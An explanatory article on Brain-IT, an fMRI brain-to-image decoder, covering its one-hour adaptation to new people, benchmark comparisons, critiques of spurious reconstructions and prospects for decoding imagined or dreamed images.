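Adaptation begins with the Universal Brain Encoder, which predicts how each voxel responds to a photograph. Brain-IT freezes the encoder's network, gives each of the new person's voxels an embedding, and adjusts these embeddings until the predictions fit the responses recorded during the hour.

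The encoder's voxel embeddings determine which of the 128 existing clusters each voxel joins. For a new person, the decoder's voxel embeddings also start from these values, whereas in the original training they started from random ones.

Beliy and colleagues then repeat Brain-IT's usual training, first matching image features and then training through the image generator, but they update only the new person's voxel embeddings. The cluster embeddings, the rest of the Brain Interaction Transformer and the generator stay frozen.

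The training data consist of the real scans from the hour and predicted scans for photographs the person never saw. The encoder has already adapted to this person, so its predictions reflect how their voxels respond.

### Why so little data can be enough

Brain-IT can learn a new person's roughly 20 million embedding numbers from little data because the frozen network limits how those numbers can affect its output, and the encoder can learn about each voxel almost separately.

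The encoder's formula for a voxel's response, given earlier, shows why. If the attention weights stay fixed, it simplifies to:

*r̂* = *e*·*u*, with *u* = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ*k*ⱼ

The frozen network computes *u* from the photograph, so only the voxel's embedding *e* is unknown. Fitting one voxel therefore resembles an ordinary regression with 256 unknowns and up to 750 measurements, one for each trial in the session. The match isn't exact, because *e* also affects the attention weights. In the group's earlier tests, embeddings a quarter as long worked almost as well, which suggests that voxels differ in fewer than 256 important ways.

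MindEye2 has a harder problem because the layer it fits to each person computes every output from all the voxels, so 750 scans have to determine thousands of weights for each output. Many sets of weights would fit those scans equally well, and most would fail on new ones. MindEye2 penalises large weights to narrow the choice, but this doesn't make up for having too few scans.

Brain-IT's decoder can't treat voxels separately either, since it has to combine all of them to produce a picture. The predicted scans should help most here, and Beliy and colleagues call them particularly important for new people. But they don't report one-hour scores without the predicted scans, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from this extra training data and how much from the network's design.

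### Results after one hour

The table compares averages over the same four participants.

| Score | Brain-IT, 1 hour | MindTuner, 1 hour | MindEye2, 1 hour | MindEye2, 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel correlation | 0.331 | 0.224 | 0.195 | 0.322 |
| Structural similarity | 0.473 | 0.420 | 0.419 | 0.431 |
| AlexNet layer 2, two-way | 97.1% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 96.1% |
| AlexNet layer 5, two-way | 98.6% | 93.6% | 90.6% | 98.6% |
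| Inception, two-way | 94.4% | 84.8% | 81.2% | 95.4% |
| CLIP, two-way | 93.0% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.648 | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.619 |
| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.370 | 0.440 | 0.468 | 0.344 |

Brain-IT does far better on every metric than the other systems that use one hour of scans. It leads MindEye2 by 13.8 percentage points in CLIP identification, compared with 3.4 points when both use all the data.

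The paper's abstract calls the one-hour results "comparable" to those of current methods trained on 40 hours. This is fair for MindEye2, since Brain-IT is better on three scores, equal on two and slightly worse on three. The three worse scores all measure content more than layout, so an hour seems to be enough to match MindEye2 on layout but not quite on content. Compared with MindTuner's 40-hour scores, Brain-IT is better on three and worse on five, mostly by small margins.

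With 40 hours of scans instead of one, Brain-IT's error rate in CLIP identification falls from 7.0% to 3.6%. But the first hour matters much more for Brain-IT than the later ones do. MindEye2's error rate is 20.8% after one hour and falls to 7.0% only with all 40.

The "hour" covers only the scans used for training. Scotti and colleagues averaged repeated viewings of each test photograph, and three viewings of 1,000 photographs take about four more hours. They also scaled each voxel's activity using figures from all the training sessions, which they say may slightly favour models trained on fewer sessions. The Brain-IT paper doesn't specify how it handled either step. Someone scanned for only an hour might therefore get worse pictures than these scores suggest.

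### Results after 15 and 30 minutes

Beliy and colleagues also tried using less than an hour of scans, but only for participant 1, whose scans are the easiest of the four to decode. Scotti and colleagues published separate scores for each participant, so the results for participant 1 can be compared directly. All figures in this table are for participant 1.

| Score | Brain-IT, 15 min | Brain-IT, 30 min | Brain-IT, 1 hour | MindEye2, 1 hour | MindEye2, 40 hours |
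| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel correlation | 0.336 | 0.378 | 0.396 | 0.235 | 0.374 |
| Structural similarity | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.439 |
| AlexNet layer 2, two-way | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 88.0% | 97.8% |
| AlexNet layer 5, two-way | 98.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 93.3% | 99.1% |
| Inception, two-way | 90.7% | 94.3% | 95.9% | 83.6% | 96.2% |
| CLIP, two-way | 91.3% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 80.8% | 93.6% |
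| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.706 | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.798 | 0.609 |
| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.404 | 0.372 | 0.348 | 0.459 | 0.338 |

These figures can't be compared with the four-person averages, because participant 1 scores higher than the other three do on average. After an hour of scans, participant 1's pixel correlation is 0.396 and the four-person average is 0.331, so the other three must average about 0.309. They would probably score lower with only 15 minutes of scans. Comparing participant 1's 0.336 after 15 minutes with the four-person average after an hour would wrongly suggest that less data gives better pictures.

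With 15 minutes of data from the same participant, Brain-IT beats the one-hour version of MindEye2 on every score, but the 40-hour version is better than Brain-IT on everything except structural similarity. With 30 minutes, Brain-IT beats the 40-hour version on the four scores that mainly reflect layout and trails it on the four that mainly reflect content. The paper's claim that less than an hour of data can match the 40-hour results of earlier methods is reasonable for 30 minutes, at least for this participant, but overstated for 15.

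There is also a problem with the paper's description of the 15-minute test. Beliy and colleagues report 450 fMRI samples, which would mean one every two seconds, but each trial lasted four. At the dataset's usual rate of 750 trials an hour, 15 minutes yields about 188 samples, and 450 would take 36 minutes. Even without any blanks or breaks between trials, 450 would take half an hour.

The number may be a mistake, and perhaps belongs to the 30-minute test. Or the test may have used more than twice as much scanning as its label indicates, in which case the 30-minute test's label is doubtful too. The published scripts don't settle the question, because the code for adapting to new people appears only in the roadmap on the group's code page.

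### Do other models need dozens of hours?

Much of the coverage of Brain-IT contrasted its one hour of scans with the dozens of hours that other models supposedly need. Monitor's *Umetna inteligenca bere misli in riše slike iz možganov*, a Slovenian report, made this contrast without qualification, while 界面's *AI“读心术”取得新进展* (2026), a Chinese report, said that existing methods "usually" need that much.

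The claim is true of most systems from 2023 and earlier, but not of every other model. Scotti and colleagues designed MindEye2 for one hour of data in 2024 and put this in the paper's title. They said they built it because existing models needed dozens of hours. Gong and colleagues tested MindTuner with one hour later that year. The Weizmann group's own paper lists both models next to Brain-IT in its one-hour results.

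There is good evidence for the narrower claim that other systems needed dozens of hours of scans to reach the quality Brain-IT reaches with one. MindEye2's pictures were much worse after one hour of scans than after 40. Its one-hour pictures had a lower pixel correlation than those from Takagi and Nishimoto's simple system trained on all the data (0.195 against 0.246), and worse CLIP identification (79.2% against 82.1%). When MindEye2 used the scan to pick the right photograph out of 300, it succeeded 57% of the time after one hour and 98% after 40.

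Scotti and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their approach gave similar quality to a single-person model trained on 40 times as much data. That was an exaggeration, because the original MindEye reached 93.3% on CLIP identification with the full data. Brain-IT makes a similar claim with much better support.

### Decoding with even less personal data

*The Pictorial Cortex* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PictorialCortex, a system that reconstructs what a new person saw without any training on that person's scans. Brain-IT can't do this because it needs examples of how a person's voxels respond to known pictures before it can compute embeddings for those voxels.

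PictorialCortex instead aligns people's brains by anatomy. It projects every brain onto a standard map of the cortical surface, and a network trained on scans of more than 40,000 people at rest compresses each map into a short code. A second network splits this code into a part *c* that should depend only on the picture and a part *n* for other variation between viewings. It also has separate embeddings for the person and for the dataset.

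To make *c* independent of the person, the researchers take two scans, *i* and *j*, recorded while people looked at the same picture. They swap the picture parts and ask a third network *C* to rebuild the original code *z*ᵢ:

*C*(*c*ⱼ, *n*ᵢ | person *i*, dataset *i*) ≈ *z*ᵢ

This works only if *c*ⱼ and *c*ᵢ contain the same information. For a new person, the system starts with a neutral placeholder instead of a personal embedding. It then generates versions of the scan as if they had come from people in the training data, extracts the picture part from each, and combines the results to guide a diffusion model.

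The combined dataset covers 219 people from four projects, while Brain-IT used data from eight. Huo and colleagues kept 13 of the 219 out of training, including participant 1 of the Natural Scenes Dataset. They report a substantial improvement in decoding without training data from the new person, but that is easier than matching a system that has adapted to an hour of the person's scans. Anatomical alignment also matches voxels by function only roughly. The method still needs more than one scan from the new person because it scales the activity using the whole session.

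Researchers at Meta have tried to get more out of a small amount of data from one person. Their model TRIBE v2 is an encoder trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people exposed to video, sound and language. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images*, the model's predictions often matched the typical brain response better than any one person's scan did.

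In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues (2026) used TRIBE v2 to predict responses to extra photographs, much as Brain-IT does with its own encoder. The main difference is that they didn't adapt TRIBE v2 to each participant, so it predicted the same response to a given photograph for everybody. They mixed these predictions with varying amounts of real data and tested how often a decoder ranked the right photograph among the top ten of 1,000.

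The predictions helped most when real scans were scarce. With about an hour of real data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, adding eight times as many predicted scans raised the success rate of a simple linear decoder by up to 53% in relative terms. With about five hours, the decoder came within roughly 10% of its performance with ten hours of real data alone, and with seven hours it matched that performance. The benefit disappeared or shrank when the researchers shuffled the predictions among the photographs, so it didn't come only from having more training examples.

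Too many predicted scans could make the results worse, and the best proportion differed between datasets and decoders. When Benchetrit and colleagues used no real scans from the participant, the linear decoder performed at about chance on the Natural Scenes Dataset. A deeper network did better than chance, but both needed real scans to get their best results.

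## How much of the picture comes from the brain and how much from the image generator?

Beliy and colleagues point out that the diffusion models in earlier systems can produce convincing pictures from poor guidance. If a scan reveals only that someone saw a giraffe, the generator can add the grass, the trees and the pattern of the coat, because it has learned what pictures of giraffes usually look like. The result may look like a successful reconstruction even though the scan contributed little more than the word "giraffe". Brain-IT uses the same kind of generator, so the same concern applies.

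*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how little information from the brain a reconstruction system needs to score well. It compressed each scan of about 14,000 voxels into a short list of numbers before passing it to Brain-Diffuser, a diffusion system from 2023. With only 50 numbers, the pictures kept 89% of the pixel correlation achieved with the full scan, 95% of the CLIP similarity and all of the structural similarity. They kept 75% on DreamSim, a measure of how alike two pictures look.

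These percentages probably understate what the brain contributes, because they include the fairly good score Brain-Diffuser gets when it receives random numbers instead of a scan. Fifty well-chosen numbers can also hold a lot of information. Mayo and colleagues estimate that the fifty numbers varied in about 16 independent ways, and 16 yes-or-no answers are enough to tell 65,536 pictures apart. Still, by the same estimate the full scans varied in more than 2,200 ways, so Brain-Diffuser came close to its best scores without using most of the variation in the data.

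### The critique from Kyoto

The most detailed criticism of these systems comes from Yukiyasu Kamitani's group in Kyoto, which built the 2019 method that fits an image to VGG features predicted from the scan. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) compared that method with Brain-Diffuser and with Takagi and Nishimoto's system.

On the Natural Scenes Dataset, Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the layout and content of the photographs. The group then tried all three methods on Deeprecon, a dataset it had collected itself, in which the test photographs come from different categories than the training ones. Both diffusion systems did much worse on Deeprecon, though their pictures still looked realistic, even when the person had seen only a simple geometric shape. The 2019 method gave faithful results on both datasets.

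The comparison isn't entirely even. The Kyoto group had developed its own method on Deeprecon, which has about 8,000 scans per person, compared with up to 30,000 in the Natural Scenes Dataset. A shortage of data could explain why the diffusion systems' pictures were wrong. But the wrong pictures looked just as realistic as correct ones, so their realism must have come from the generator.

In another test, the researchers shuffled each voxel's values among the test scans, which destroyed any link between a scan and its photograph. They used Takagi and Nishimoto's system to generate five pictures from each shuffled scan and kept the one most similar to the true photograph. Some of the pictures they kept were convincing. Takagi and Nishimoto had chosen the pictures for their original paper in the same way, though in a later report they picked three of the five at random.

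Good matches can occur by chance this easily because the photographs are so alike. When Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the captions of the Natural Scenes Dataset by their CLIP embeddings, they found about 40 clusters, most of which they could describe in a word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". Training and test photographs fell into the same clusters, and for many test photographs, the training set contained others with nearly the same subject and composition.

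The group therefore removed one cluster at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing photographs, and tested Brain-Diffuser's feature predictions on that cluster. Often none of the predictions matched the right cluster, and they were instead closer to clusters still in the training data. Yet two-way identification, the field's most common type of score, often stayed above chance, so it barely reflected the failure.

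Even with nothing removed, the predicted CLIP features almost never identified the right photograph when the alternatives were the 8,859 training photographs. VGG features did moderately well on the same test. The group concludes that the diffusion systems mostly classify a scan into a familiar category and then invent a picture to match.

### Why decoders fall back on familiar pictures

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Brain-Diffuser predicts image features by linear regression. If *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the features of the training photographs, its prediction for a new scan is always a mixture of them:

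*ŷ* = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ

The scan determines only the weights *m*. If every training photograph showed either a giraffe or a pizza, the prediction for a bicycle would be a mixture of giraffe and pizza features, however clear the scan was. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. They warn that more flexible networks, including transformers, may be even more prone to it because they can fit the training data more closely.

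In their simulations, a decoder trained on a few clusters never identified a new one. With enough different clusters, it identified new ones as reliably as familiar ones, even with the same total number of training examples. The number of clusters required grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, which is encouraging because covering the whole feature space would take exponentially more examples. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, 2025) offers a way to measure how severely a set of images limits a decoder without using brain data. It also shows that when each feature depends on only a few voxels, selecting those voxels can reduce the error in small datasets.

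The Kyoto group also worked out how high two-way identification can go when a decoder recognises only categories. With *k* equally common categories, and a probability *q* of choosing correctly between photographs from different categories, the expected score is:

score = (1/*k*) × 50% + (1 − 1/*k*) × *q*

A method that perfectly recognized each image's category, and nothing else, would score 75% if there were two categories. With 40 categories it would score 98.8%, which is higher than Brain-IT's 96.4% on CLIP identification. Brain-IT's score therefore can't show that a reconstruction contains anything beyond the category.

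A realistic appearance is even weaker evidence. It was more informative when a program could hardly produce a natural-looking picture without good information from the brain. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which uses image reconstruction to illustrate how generative AI can mislead scientists, notes that genuine and spurious reconstructions now look equally realistic. It recommends a hard identification test instead. With 100 closely matched candidates, a genuine reconstruction might match the right one about 90% of the time and a spurious one about 1%, so a correct match would be strong evidence that the reconstruction is genuine.

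### Does the critique apply to Brain-IT?

Brain-IT's 1,000-way test is much harder to pass by recognising categories alone. A decoder that can sort the 1,000 test photographs into 40 categories, but can't tell photographs in the same category apart, would pick the right one at most 4% of the time, whatever the sizes of the categories. Brain-IT scored 39.3% for participant 1. To reach that score from categories alone, a decoder would need at least 393 categories, with fewer than three photographs in each on average. MindEye2 scored 23.8%, which is also well above 4%. "Classify and invent" is therefore too simple a description of either system, at least on this dataset.

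However, the wrong answers in that test were other test photographs. The Kyoto group used training photographs, which makes the test harder because a decoder's mistakes tend to resemble what it was trained on. Beliy and colleagues don't report results for that version.

Brain-IT's design also addresses some of the criticism. Its structural branch recovers a rough layout without a diffusion model, and this sketch matches the photographs' pixels better than the finished picture does. The branch predicts VGG features, which did better in the Kyoto tests, and turns them into an image with a generator that was not trained on photographs. Shirakawa and colleagues tested this combination on the true features of a photograph and could recover the image reasonably well from as deep as the 13th of VGG's 19 layers. The two diffusion systems they tested failed the equivalent check, producing pictures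 with the right subject but a different appearance. Brain-IT's diffusion model, taken from MindEye2, passes the check.

When the scan is unclear, the Brain Interaction Transformer may use a typical layout, so the sketch doesn't come entirely from the brain either.

The main gap is in the testing. Brain-IT's training and test photographs all come from COCO. The training data for CLIP and Stable Diffusion XL may include some of the test photographs, since COCO is freely available online. The Kyoto group recommends testing with images that have never been online, as well as simple artificial ones. Beliy and colleagues report no results for shapes, drawings or another dataset, and they don't show what Brain-IT generates from shuffled scans. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of research on mental imagery, uses shuffled scans to detect pictures that come mainly from the generator.

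Nobody has published a test of what happens when someone looks at a plain black cross. The sketch might well show a cross, which the diffusion model might then turn into a signpost or an aeroplane.

### Decoding a missing category

*Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* provides some evidence on how Brain-IT handles unfamiliar content. The researchers removed one category at a time from a participant's training data, then tested the decoders on photographs that contained the missing category. The table shows how often the reconstruction included the same object as the photograph.

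| System | Category in the training data | Category removed | Removed, but predicted scans added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain-IT | 49.5% | 31.2% | 38.6% |
| MindEye2 | 44.3% | 9.6% | 28.8% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 33.0% | 7.3% | 27.3% |

Brain-IT kept 63% of its success rate, while the other two kept 22%. Brain-IT's two-way CLIP score fell only from 95.0% to 91.9%, which again shows that this score is a poor way to detect missing objects.

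The other participants' data still included the category, so it wasn't entirely new to Brain-IT. MindEye2 had the same help but benefited much less. Brain-IT may have benefited more because it matches individual voxels across people, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this matching. It also doesn't show how Brain-IT would do if nobody's data included the category.

The last column shows the effect of adding predicted scans for photographs of the missing category, which recovered about 40% of Brain-IT's loss. The published version of Brain-IT always trains on predicted scans, so it should be less affected by gaps in a person's data than the version in the middle column, as long as the added photographs cover the missing category.

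Such gaps are common when someone has spent only an hour in the scanner. In random samples of 225 photographs, which the researchers treat as an hour of scanning, an average of 31.5 of COCO's 80 object types appeared in five photographs or fewer.

### When Brain-IT gets it wrong

Beliy and colleagues show two kinds of failure. In some, the content is roughly right but the layout is wrong, as you would expect if the generator received good information about the subject and filled in a typical scene. In others, the layout is roughly right because the structural branch has found real shapes and colours, but the generator has turned them into the wrong things.

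The finished picture doesn't reliably reveal either problem, because the generator makes correct and incorrect details look equally sharp. Large differences between the sketch and the finished picture could be a warning, but the paper doesn't test this or report how common each kind of failure is. It suggests that some errors may come from the limits of fMRI itself, and that richer image features might fix others.

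### Asking questions instead of drawing a picture

One way to find out what a scan contains is to use it to answer questions about the photograph, without reconstructing the picture. *Brain-IT-VQA* (Beliy, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2026) does this by connecting the Brain Interaction Transformer to a language model. The transformer predicts CLIP features from the scan, and a second network filters them according to the question. The transformer also predicts a set of vectors in the language model's input format. The system averages these vectors with the second network's output and passes the result to the language model, which writes the answer.

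The group also built a new set of questions, NSD-VQA, with about 20 for each of the dataset's 73,000 photographs. An AI model described the objects, colours, positions and setting in each photograph, and software turned the descriptions into questions in 20 categories. A second AI model checked the object counts, and the group kept only the counts on which both models agreed. It also removed questions so that no single answer was correct more than 70% of the time in any category.

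The table gives the system's average accuracy for participants 1, 2, 5 and 7, and its accuracy when it received the question but no scan.

| Question | With the scan | Without the scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a person? | 93.3% | 47.8% |
| Indoors or outdoors? | 93.0% | 50.0% |
| Is there an animal? | 89.6% | 52.6% |
| Foreground or background? | 73.6% | 33.0% |
| How many? | 71.6% | 41.9% |
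| Which vehicle? | 70.7% | 28.9% |
| Which animal? | 62.3% | 7.7% |
| What kind of place? | 60.2% | 2.5% |
| What colour? | 47.8% | 41.8% |

The scan clearly helps with most questions, and the system is best at broad ones. It can usually detect an animal but is much less reliable at identifying which one. An image generator has to draw a particular animal, with a particular coat and posture, even when the scan indicates only that an animal is present.

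The figures without the scan are probably too low as a baseline, because the group trained the system to rely on scans and then tested it without them. A model trained to answer from the question alone could learn the most common answers, and would surely name the right kind of place more than 2.5% of the time. This problem matters less for yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right about 50% of the time.

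The scan adds only six points on colour, which is surprising because Brain-IT's sketches often get colours right. But a sketch can do this with a patch of red in roughly the right place, while the question requires linking the colour to a particular object. Brain-IT-VQA also has no counterpart to the structural branch. The low score may therefore reflect what this system extracts rather than what the scan contains.

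Overall, Brain-IT-VQA answered 73.8% of the questions correctly, slightly more than an earlier system, MindLLM, which answered 72.6% correctly. For participant 1, it was much better than MindLLM at naming the kind of place (61.7% against 43.6%) but worse at counting and at telling foreground from background.

VQA-v2, an older set of questions, allows a direct comparison between answering from a scan and answering from a Brain-IT picture. For participant 1, Brain-IT-VQA answered 57.0% of the questions correctly from the scan. A similar language model answered 52.8% correctly from Brain-IT's reconstructions and 72.3% from the original photographs. The reconstructions preserve much of the information needed to answer these questions, but making a picture seems to lose or overwrite some of what the scan contains. Part of the 4.2-point difference between scan and reconstruction may instead come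 from training Brain-IT-VQA on this type of question.

### Searching brain activity for concepts

In *BrainExplore*, a joint project of the Weizmann Institute and MIT, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) looked for visual concepts in brain activity without generating pictures or answers. They divided the visual cortex into known regions and broke down the activity in each into recurring patterns. Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of patterns and rebuilds each scan from as few of them as possible. It received only brain activity, not images or labels.

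To interpret a pattern, the researchers collected the photographs that activated it most strongly. AI models captioned these photographs and suggested what the photographs had in common. The researchers compiled thousands of suggestions into a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth" or "surfing", and had AI models label every photograph with the concepts that applied. A pattern's score for a concept is the share of its most activating photographs that have that label, with rare concepts counting up to double. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that only a quarter of those photographs show the concept.

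Using only real scans, the sparse autoencoder found patterns scoring above 0.5 for an average of 104 concepts per participant. Adding predicted scans raised this to 219. Combining the autoencoder with another method raised it to 250, or 19% of the dictionary, though only 58 concepts scored above 0.8. Across the visual cortex, the autoencoder produced about 9,000 patterns that scored above 0.5 for at least one concept.

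Many of the results agree with earlier neuroscience. For instance, patterns in an area known to respond to bodies matched particular sports and actions, and patterns in a scene area matched landscapes and types of building. The overlap between participants is less clear. Any two participants shared 67% to 84% of the concepts found in a region, but this was significantly more than in a randomised comparison in only two of nine regions. The overlap across all eight participants was smaller, at 35% to 61%, but significant in six regions.

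These numbers are harder to interpret because the predicted scans come from an encoder that uses features from the image network DINOv2. Some of the neat concepts may reflect that network more than the brain. When Wasserman and colleagues kept the same patterns but scored them using real scans alone, the share of concepts above 0.5 fell from 21.5% to 9.8%. Real scans are noisier and there are far fewer of them, so some drop is expected. The remaining 9.8%, about 130 concepts, is better evidence of what fMRI itself can reveal. The researchers say that confirming the previously unreported patterns will take new experiments designed to test them.

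## Could Brain-IT show what people imagine or dream?

Beliy and colleagues tested Brain-IT only on scans of people who were looking at photographs. In their paper's introduction, they suggest that image reconstruction might help researchers study mental imagery and dreams, but they report no experiments on either. Some press coverage made this clear. Jeffay wrote that nobody had shown Brain-IT reconstructing dreams or arbitrary thoughts, and בליזובסקי also included intentions.

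Other groups have tried similar decoders on imagined pictures. The decoders usually do worse on these than on seen pictures, and MindEye2, whose image generator Brain-IT uses, does much worse.

### How imagining differs from seeing

When you look at a giraffe, signals travel from the eyes to the early visual areas and on to areas that respond to objects and scenes. When you imagine one, signals travel largely in the other direction, from frontal, parietal and higher visual areas back towards the early ones, according to *Seeing Without Seeing*, the November 2026 review of research on mental imagery. The activity that reaches the early areas is weaker and coarser than when you see something. Imagining and seeing look more alike in the higher areas, which deal more with what a thing is than where it is. Imagined pictures also take longer to appear in brain recordings, last longer and are less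 precise.

In an experiment described in the review, Reddy and colleagues trained classifiers to use fMRI scans to distinguish four kinds of object, with 25% expected from guessing. The classifiers scored 67% when people saw the objects and 50% when people imagined them. Training on one state and testing on the other gave 47% and 52%, so much of the information about objects carried over. But in the brain areas laid out like a map of the visual field, the classifiers beat guessing only when both training and testing used seen objects.

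Early visual areas still carry some information about imagined pictures. Naselaris and colleagues asked people to memorise artworks and later recall them. An encoder fitted to seen pictures picked out the recalled artwork from thousands of candidates at a rate well above chance, even when it used only voxels from the first two visual areas.

It matters for decoding whether the signal is merely weaker or the brain represents imagined things differently. The review writes the response *x* to some content *s* roughly as:

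*x* = *A* *f*(*s*) + noise

Here *f* is the brain's code for the content and *A* is the strength of the signal. If imagining lowers only *A*, researchers can average more scans and keep using a decoder trained on scans of people seeing images. If *f* changes, that decoder will make errors even on a scan without noise. The review finds that a changed code fits the evidence from early visual areas, while a weaker signal could explain the results elsewhere.

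Part of that evidence comes from people with aphantasia, who can't form mental pictures at will. Chang and colleagues could use activity in the first visual area to decode what these people were trying to imagine, as well as they could for anyone else. But patterns from seeing and imagining could be used to decode each other only in people with ordinary imagery. These results also mean that a decodable pattern in the visual cortex doesn't prove that someone is experiencing a picture.

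All this makes it harder to apply Brain-IT to imagined or dreamed images. Its voxel embeddings represent how each voxel responds when a person is looking at pictures, and its coarse sketch depends on layout information, which carries over worst from seeing to imagining.

### Tests on imagined pictures

The main test of image decoders on imagined pictures is NSD-Imagery, which Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues published in 2025. The team included Kay and Naselaris, who led the Natural Scenes Dataset. That dataset's eight participants returned to the scanner after learning to associate letters with 18 things: six simple shapes, six complex scenes and six words for concepts. According to *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025), a letter cued them to picture one of these as vividly as they could without seeing it.

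Each person completed 576 trials in 12 runs, including 144 trials of a separate attention task that is not part of the benchmark. If the runs were equally long, each person completed 288 imagery trials, or 16 for each item. In other runs the participants looked at the pictures, so researchers can compare how well the same decoder works when a picture is seen and when it is imagined.

The decoders had trained only on scans of people viewing photographs. To test each reconstruction, human raters looked at the true picture and chose the better match from two options, the reconstruction and another that the same system had made from a different scan. The test is fair in that both options come from the same generator and look about equally realistic. The scores below, from *Seeing Without Seeing*, are averages for participants 1, 2, 5 and 7, where guessing would give 50%.

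| System | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined | Concepts, imagined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| MindEye | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% | 71.0% |
| Kyoto method (2019) | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% | 55.7% |
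| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.0% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 48.3% | 53.1% |

MindEye2 scored highest on seen scenes, but on imagined scenes it scored lower than every system except Takagi and Nishimoto's, whose overall scores didn't differ reliably from guessing for either seen or imagined content. On imagined shapes, MindEye2 did no better than guessing. MIRAGE, designed with mental imagery in mind, uses a simple regression to predict both text and image features and did best on all three kinds of imagined content.

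Kneeland and colleagues concluded that performance on seen images is a poor guide to performance on imagined ones, and that simple linear decoders, or those that combine text and image features, carry over better than complex ones. The evidence for the first conclusion rests heavily on one system, MindEye2. The review puts the losses at between 5.9 and 26.1 percentage points, but its average for imagined content includes the concepts, which have no seen version. On shapes and scenes alone, MindEye2 loses about 25 points, while the other four systems that beat guessing lose only about five to eight and stay in almost the same order.

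All of them do less well on automatic measures. On shapes and scenes together, MIRAGE's pixel correlation dropped from 0.221 for seen pictures to 0.104 for imagined ones, and its CLIP identification from 66.7% to 57.5%. MindEye2's pixel correlation fell to 0.036 for imagined pictures. Human raters could often tell which picture a reconstruction was meant to show, but that doesn't require a close likeness.

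The participants were also recalling particular pictures they had memorised. Five of the six scenes were photographs that all eight participants had viewed repeatedly in the original experiment. The researchers averaged several trials of each item, so these results don't show what a decoder could do with a single attempt to imagine something. Picturing something new is a different task, and the review found no study that had reconstructed a newly invented image and scored it against a target picture.

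Earlier results from Kyoto were mixed. Shen and colleagues asked three people to recall 25 images they had memorised. In two-way comparisons, human judges matched reconstructions of imagined artificial shapes to the right shape 83% of the time, compared with 91% for seen shapes. When the matching was done by pixel correlation instead, the figure for imagined shapes was only 52%. Reconstructions of imagined photographs were poor. Koide-Majima and colleagues later raised two-way identification of imagined photographs from 50.4% to 75.6% on the same dataset, using a generator that more strongly favoured realistic images. However, they scored each method with the similarity measure it optimised, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

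*AVID* (2026) presents an fMRI dataset for decoding the mental pictures people form when they hear sounds.

### Would Brain-IT do better than MindEye2?

Brain-IT might not be able to show what people imagine or dream. It is a large non-linear system, and its joint training with the generator uses only real and predicted scans of people looking at pictures. That could make it more sensitive to the change from seeing to imagining.

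But the benchmark doesn't show which part of MindEye2 failed, and Brain-IT replaces the part that turns voxels into features. Brain-IT's structural branch is also related to the Kyoto method, whose score dropped only about six points from seen to imagined pictures. It would be surprising if Brain-IT kept its whole lead on imagined pictures, but the existing results don't rule out a smaller lead.

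This would be fairly easy to check because NSD-Imagery contains scans of the same eight people the Weizmann group trained Brain-IT on, so the system already has embeddings for their voxels. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* ran this kind of test on another decoder, applying it to the imagery scans directly after training on the Natural Scenes Dataset.

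Adapting Brain-IT to imagery would be harder. In principle, researchers could refit the voxel embeddings to imagery scans, much as the Weizmann group does for a new person, but 18 items are very few to learn from. They couldn't rely on the encoder to generate more scans, because it predicts how a brain responds to seeing a picture rather than imagining one.

### Describing recalled videos in words

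A decoder can avoid some of these difficulties by producing a description instead of a picture, because information about content survives better than information about layout. Tomoyasu Horikawa, of NTT Communication Science Laboratories in Japan, did this in November 2025 with a method he calls mind captioning. He told Scientific American that earlier attempts had identified only key words from a video and missed the wider context, such as who was in it and what they did.

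Horikawa ran captions of short videos through a language model to get a list of features for each. He then trained a linear decoder to predict those features from the brain activity of people watching the videos. To turn a new scan into text, the software starts with an almost empty sentence, and a second language model repeatedly generates replacement words. The software keeps the changes that bring the sentence's features closer to those decoded from the brain, until a readable description emerges.

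When people were watching videos, the decoder's descriptions identified the right video from 100 candidates about half the time. Horikawa also applied the decoder to scans of people recalling videos from memory. For the best participants, it identified the right video nearly 40% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Alex Huth, who also decodes language from brain scans, said it was "surprising you can get that much detail".

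This is strong evidence that scans of people recalling scenes contain information about what happened in those scenes, but not that anyone can recover how they looked. A correct sentence about a person jumping off a rock fits thousands of pictures, so an image generator would have to invent most of the picture. As with NSD-Imagery, people were recalling material that the researcher had chosen.

### What researchers have decoded from sleep

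Horikawa had studied dreams much earlier. In 2013 he and three colleagues in Yukiyasu Kamitani's group in Kyoto published a study in *Science* in which three people slept in an fMRI scanner. The researchers also recorded the sleepers' electrical brain activity, woke them shortly after they had fallen asleep, and asked what they had just been seeing. They repeated this until each person had given around 200 reports with visual content.

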